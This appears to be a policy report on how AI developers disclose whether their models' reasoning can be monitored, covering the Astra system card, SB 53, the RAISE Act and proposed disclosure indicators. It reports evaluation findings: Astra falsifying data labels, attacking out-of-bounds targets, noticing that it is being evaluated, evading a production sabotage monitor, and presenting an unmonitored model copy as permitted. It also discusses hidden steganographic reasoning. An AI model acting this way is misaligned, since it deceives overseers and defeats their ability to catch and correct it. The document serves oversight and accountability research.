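Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings are in the same card, had a similar problem. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. However, across Apollo's tests at one high effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples. Apollo had only three days for its tests and could see the reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

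In AISI's simulated security tests, Astra sometimes attacked out-of-bounds targets, and it often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was simulated. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would treat a real one.

Evidence from a model's internals is less common in these reports. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in its audits, as described earlier. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to reading a model's reasoning, including methods based on activations.

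Readers of a report also need to know which monitor produced a result. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's services while doing an ordinary coding task. A monitor built for that test, with access to the full record, caught almost all of the sabotage, but OpenAI had designed it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. When OpenAI ran its production system on the same test, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team. The first result shows that the record contained enough evidence to detect the sabotage, but the production result better indicates whether anyone would have intervened in time.

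The date of the report matters too, because its contents can change. OpenAI revised Astra's card several times in September 2026. It corrected health results after finding a misconfigured test, removed a confusing comparison chart and added limitations to the alignment section.

### What the law requires

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

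*SB 53*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer can put all of this in a system card.

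Large developers must also publish a framework for managing these risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They send summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't request these summaries, even though internal use includes the kind of work in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

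SB 53 doesn't require explanations to be faithful, stable or readable, and it doesn't mention reasoning traces. Its closest rule is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer that advertised a monitor's near-perfect test results, knowing that its production monitor missed many of the same attacks, might violate the ban. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it doesn't cover a company that honestly relies on a weak test. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

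Developers must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and reasoning traces could also matter to this duty. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count. A developer may need the model's reasoning to tell deception from a mistake, so developers could report fewer incidents if their models are harder to monitor. The definition is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face incident did not trigger mandatory reporting.

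New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Large developers will have to publish safety protocols. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which draws on law firms' summaries, lists a framework for catastrophic risk and a transparency report containing much the same basic facts as California's, such as release date and supported languages.

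In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which they report on the risks of their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office.

California's law could still affect how developers report on reasoning traces, because a large developer's framework must describe its approach to incorporating "industry-consensus best practices". If developers agreed on how to measure monitorability, each large developer would have to explain its approach to that standard, even without new legislation.

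### Five proposed indicators

Davies and Bearman propose measures that could serve this purpose. They argue that monitoring a model's reasoning depends on a chain of five conditions, and they choose an indicator for each. When several indicators worsen at once, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

| Indicator | Question | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
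| Third-party access and architecture | Does the model still reason in text, and does it need to? | Raw traces for qualified outsiders, with details of the model's design that they can check |
| Naturalness | Can people read the reasoning? | An average readability score from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Does the reasoning match the computation? | Results of several tests, from before and after the final stage of training |
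| Detection | Does the monitor catch harmful behaviour? | The share of harmful behaviour that evades it |
| Uplift | Does reading the reasoning help? | Results for monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both |

Access to the reasoning traces comes first because outsiders need them to check the other four. Architecture matters because a model can keep writing out its reasoning even when it no longer needs to. Media reports suggest that Astra has a "looped transformer" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this, but it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Outsiders would need details of the design to check this claim.

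A language model calibrated against human ratings would score each trace for naturalness, from unintelligible to easy to follow. Averaging the scores could hide the traces that matter most. If 99 traces score 4 and one scores 0, the average is 3.96, and the unreadable trace could be the one planning an attack. Readable text can also be useless to a monitor. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, Astra wrote clearly about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The text contained none of the reasoning behind the answer.

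Catching this is the job of the faithfulness tests. Davies and Bearman want at least three kinds because each detects a different failure:

- Hint tests like Anthropic's can reveal a justification that the model made up afterwards.
- Altering or removing parts of the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it.
- Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning can reveal a hidden code. If the model then does worse, the exact words were carrying information that a reader can't see.

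For detection, developers would state how the monitor they tested differs from the one they use in production, which would make the two results of OpenAI's sabotage test easier to interpret. For uplift, they would report each type of threat separately as well as an overall figure, because reasoning can also mislead a monitor. If reading the reasoning raises detection by 20 points for one threat and lowers it by 10 for another, the average gain of 5 points does not show the drop. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra presented an unmonitored copy of a model as a permitted experiment, and a specialised monitor with the full record accepted that description.

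### How the indicators were chosen

Davies and Bearman began with 21 candidates from research papers, developers' reports and other sources. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, whether there is a good way to measure it, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it and how willing developers would be to publish it. For each condition, they generally chose the candidate with the highest total score.

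They made some exceptions. Third-party access scored 22 out of 25 and architecture details only 17, but they included both because seeing the reasoning doesn't show that the model needs it. For faithfulness, they combined three tests that scored 19 or 20. Naturalness tied with the length and coverage of the reasoning at 18, and uplift tied with computing power per reasoning token at 16. They chose the more direct measure in each tie.

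Choosing within each condition ensures that every part of the chain is measured, but it excludes some candidates that scored higher than the winners in other conditions. For example, the list leaves out real incidents in which a model got past a monitor. These scored 18, two points more than uplift but one less than the detection rate in tests. Davies and Bearman consider them the most direct evidence of failure, but expect developers to resist publishing them.

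The totals also give every criterion equal weight, so a highly informative measure can rank low because it is hard to publish. Training pressure on the reasoning, the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, got 5 for informativeness but only 12 overall, because outsiders can't verify it and developers consider it sensitive. A one-point difference means little because, as Davies and Bearman acknowledge, they defined only the scores of 1 and 5 and left the middle of the scale to judgement. Nor did anyone score the candidates independently, though Davies and Bearman consulted about ten researchers.

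### What the three developers disclose

Davies and Bearman compared the latest system cards and published research of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the five indicators. All three developers fully disclosed uplift and partly disclosed the other four. Disclosures were usually partial because the developer tested only one method or type of task, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

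OpenAI was the first to report uplift with a standard release, in the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic compares monitors with and without access to reasoning on SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent pursues a hidden side task. It also scores unfaithful thinking in its automated audits and continues to find some, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind reports readability in the proposed form but covers faithfulness mainly in separate research.

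Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. This is true only if partial disclosures count, since uplift is the only indicator that any developer has fully disclosed. The audit therefore shows that companies can report something about each condition, but not that they can or will publish everything proposed. Even the uplift results use different tasks and measures, so readers can't use them to rank the three companies.

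### Labelling the evidence for a claim

Developers can also claim more than their published numbers support. Li and colleagues propose that every claim about a model's reasoning come with a short statement of its evidence. The statement names the property claimed, such as faithfulness or monitorability, and the models and cases the claim covers. It also specifies the material examined and which of four access levels it belongs to: internal computation, raw reasoning, reasoning that the company has summarised or filtered, or the explanation shown to users. A result for raw reasoning doesn't automatically apply to a summary, which may leave out the doubts and corrections that a monitor needs.

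The statement then marks each link that the claim depends on as supported, unsupported or assumed. If every link is supported, the conclusion is "licensed", meaning that the evidence justifies it. If any link is unsupported, it is "not licensed". If some links are assumed but none is unsupported, it is "conditionally licensed", and the statement should include a way to test the assumptions.

For example, OpenAI's card for Astra states, "Our current evaluations indicate Astra is not able to perform steganographic CoT reasoning". Steganographic reasoning is reasoning hidden inside text that seems to be about something else. The evidence described earlier would support roughly the following statement:

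| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Monitorability of secret tasks that require written reasoning |
| Material and access level | Raw reasoning and actions, from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection |
| From the reasoning and actions to the monitor's verdict | Supported: the monitor with the full record caught every such task |
| From Astra's computation to its reasoning | Assumed: the readable words contain the reasoning that Astra used |

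This is enough to conclude that OpenAI's monitor can catch such tasks in cases like those tested. It doesn't by itself show that Astra didn't hide its reasoning, because the monitor also saw Astra's actions and may have caught the tasks from those alone. OpenAI could test whether Astra hid its reasoning by giving a monitor only the reasoning from the same tasks, and by rewording the reasoning to see whether Astra does worse.

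"Not able" is a still stronger claim, since a model may have an ability that a particular set of instructions doesn't bring out. Davies and Bearman cite research in which language models learned to encode their reasoning when training penalised what they wrote. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card, likewise treats the claim about steganography as unjustified. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* is better worded, because it says only that the company has "not seen evidence" of such reasoning.

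However, Li and colleagues' rules favor a developer that doesn't test a link over one whose test is inconclusive, much as some audit rules reward a company for leaving factors out. An inconclusive test makes the link "unsupported" and the verdict "not licensed", while an untested link counts as "assumed" and the verdict is "conditionally licensed". Treating links with inconclusive tests as assumed would remove the penalty for testing, provided the developer still had to publish the result.

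### Comparing developers and preventing gaming

The indicators and labels do not make private tests comparable. Suppose two developers' monitors both catch every easy case of sabotage and 70 percent of hard ones. If hard cases make up 10 percent of one developer's test and half of the other's, the first reports that 3 percent of the sabotage evaded its monitor and the second reports 15 percent, so the developer with the harder test looks worse. Comparisons over time have the same problem, and OpenAI warns readers not to compare safety scores from its older cards directly with new ones.

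Davies and Bearman want standard scenarios for detection and uplift, but they don't prescribe particular tests because they want developers to be able to adopt better methods and expect a fixed test to be easier to game. This freedom also lets a developer choose the test that makes its model look best. As a reasonable compromise, outsiders could run one common test, with some secret cases, on every model while developers continue to publish their own results. Outside researchers have already tested the faithfulness of 18 frontier models, and METR has built an independent benchmark for monitorability.

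Developers can also train models to score well on published metrics. For example, a developer could train a model to mention every hint in its prompt, which would improve its score on the hint test whether or not the hints affected its answers. Davies and Bearman reply that complementary indicators make this harder, because a high faithfulness score would look odd next to a poor detection rate. That helps when the scores conflict, but training on the reasoning might improve several scores at once while making the reasoning less trustworthy. Outsiders would then need to know how the developer trained the model, which the five indicators don't cover.

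### Trade secrets and outside verification

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish a model's raw reasoning. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and material that could threaten security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

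Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers, Independent Verification Organizations or evaluators embedded in the company. There is some precedent. Developers shared internal models and raw reasoning with METR for a risk assessment in early 2026. Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning when a specific check justifies it. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share details of its architecture if they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of accidental leaks.

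Goyal and colleagues point out that embedded evaluators have more access than a larger group of outside auditors would, but are less independent. Embedded evaluators could check how a company trained its model and whether the monitor in the report is the one it uses, while outside auditors could run the common tests. Embedded evaluators would also weaken the main argument for leaving training pressure off the list, which is that nobody outside the company can verify it.

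Either group would need a reliable standard for judging monitors. Li and colleagues note that once a monitor may be better than people at a task, its agreement with human reviewers no longer proves that it is right. If the monitor claims to have found a security flaw, for example, an evaluator could instead run the exploit to see whether it works.

### Releasing a model after a poor result

Even a verified report doesn't stop a company from releasing the model. OpenAI released Astra despite reporting its lower monitorability, and Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability. They still value disclosure because it lets others respond and reassures each developer that its competitors are bearing the same burdens. The Astra results attracted attention, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, who pressed OpenAI for a risk assessment.

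Other researchers want developers to do more than report. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues to track "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Developers would also publish a policy on which architectures could reduce monitorability and how they would weigh that loss against better performance. Shah and Dragan would require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to demonstrate before release that its model is no harder to monitor.

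In Astra's card, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain point unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't specify that point in the card, but plans to share more about its approach in the coming months. To make the promise checkable, OpenAI would have to name the test, the monitor and the lowest acceptable score before it has results for its next model.
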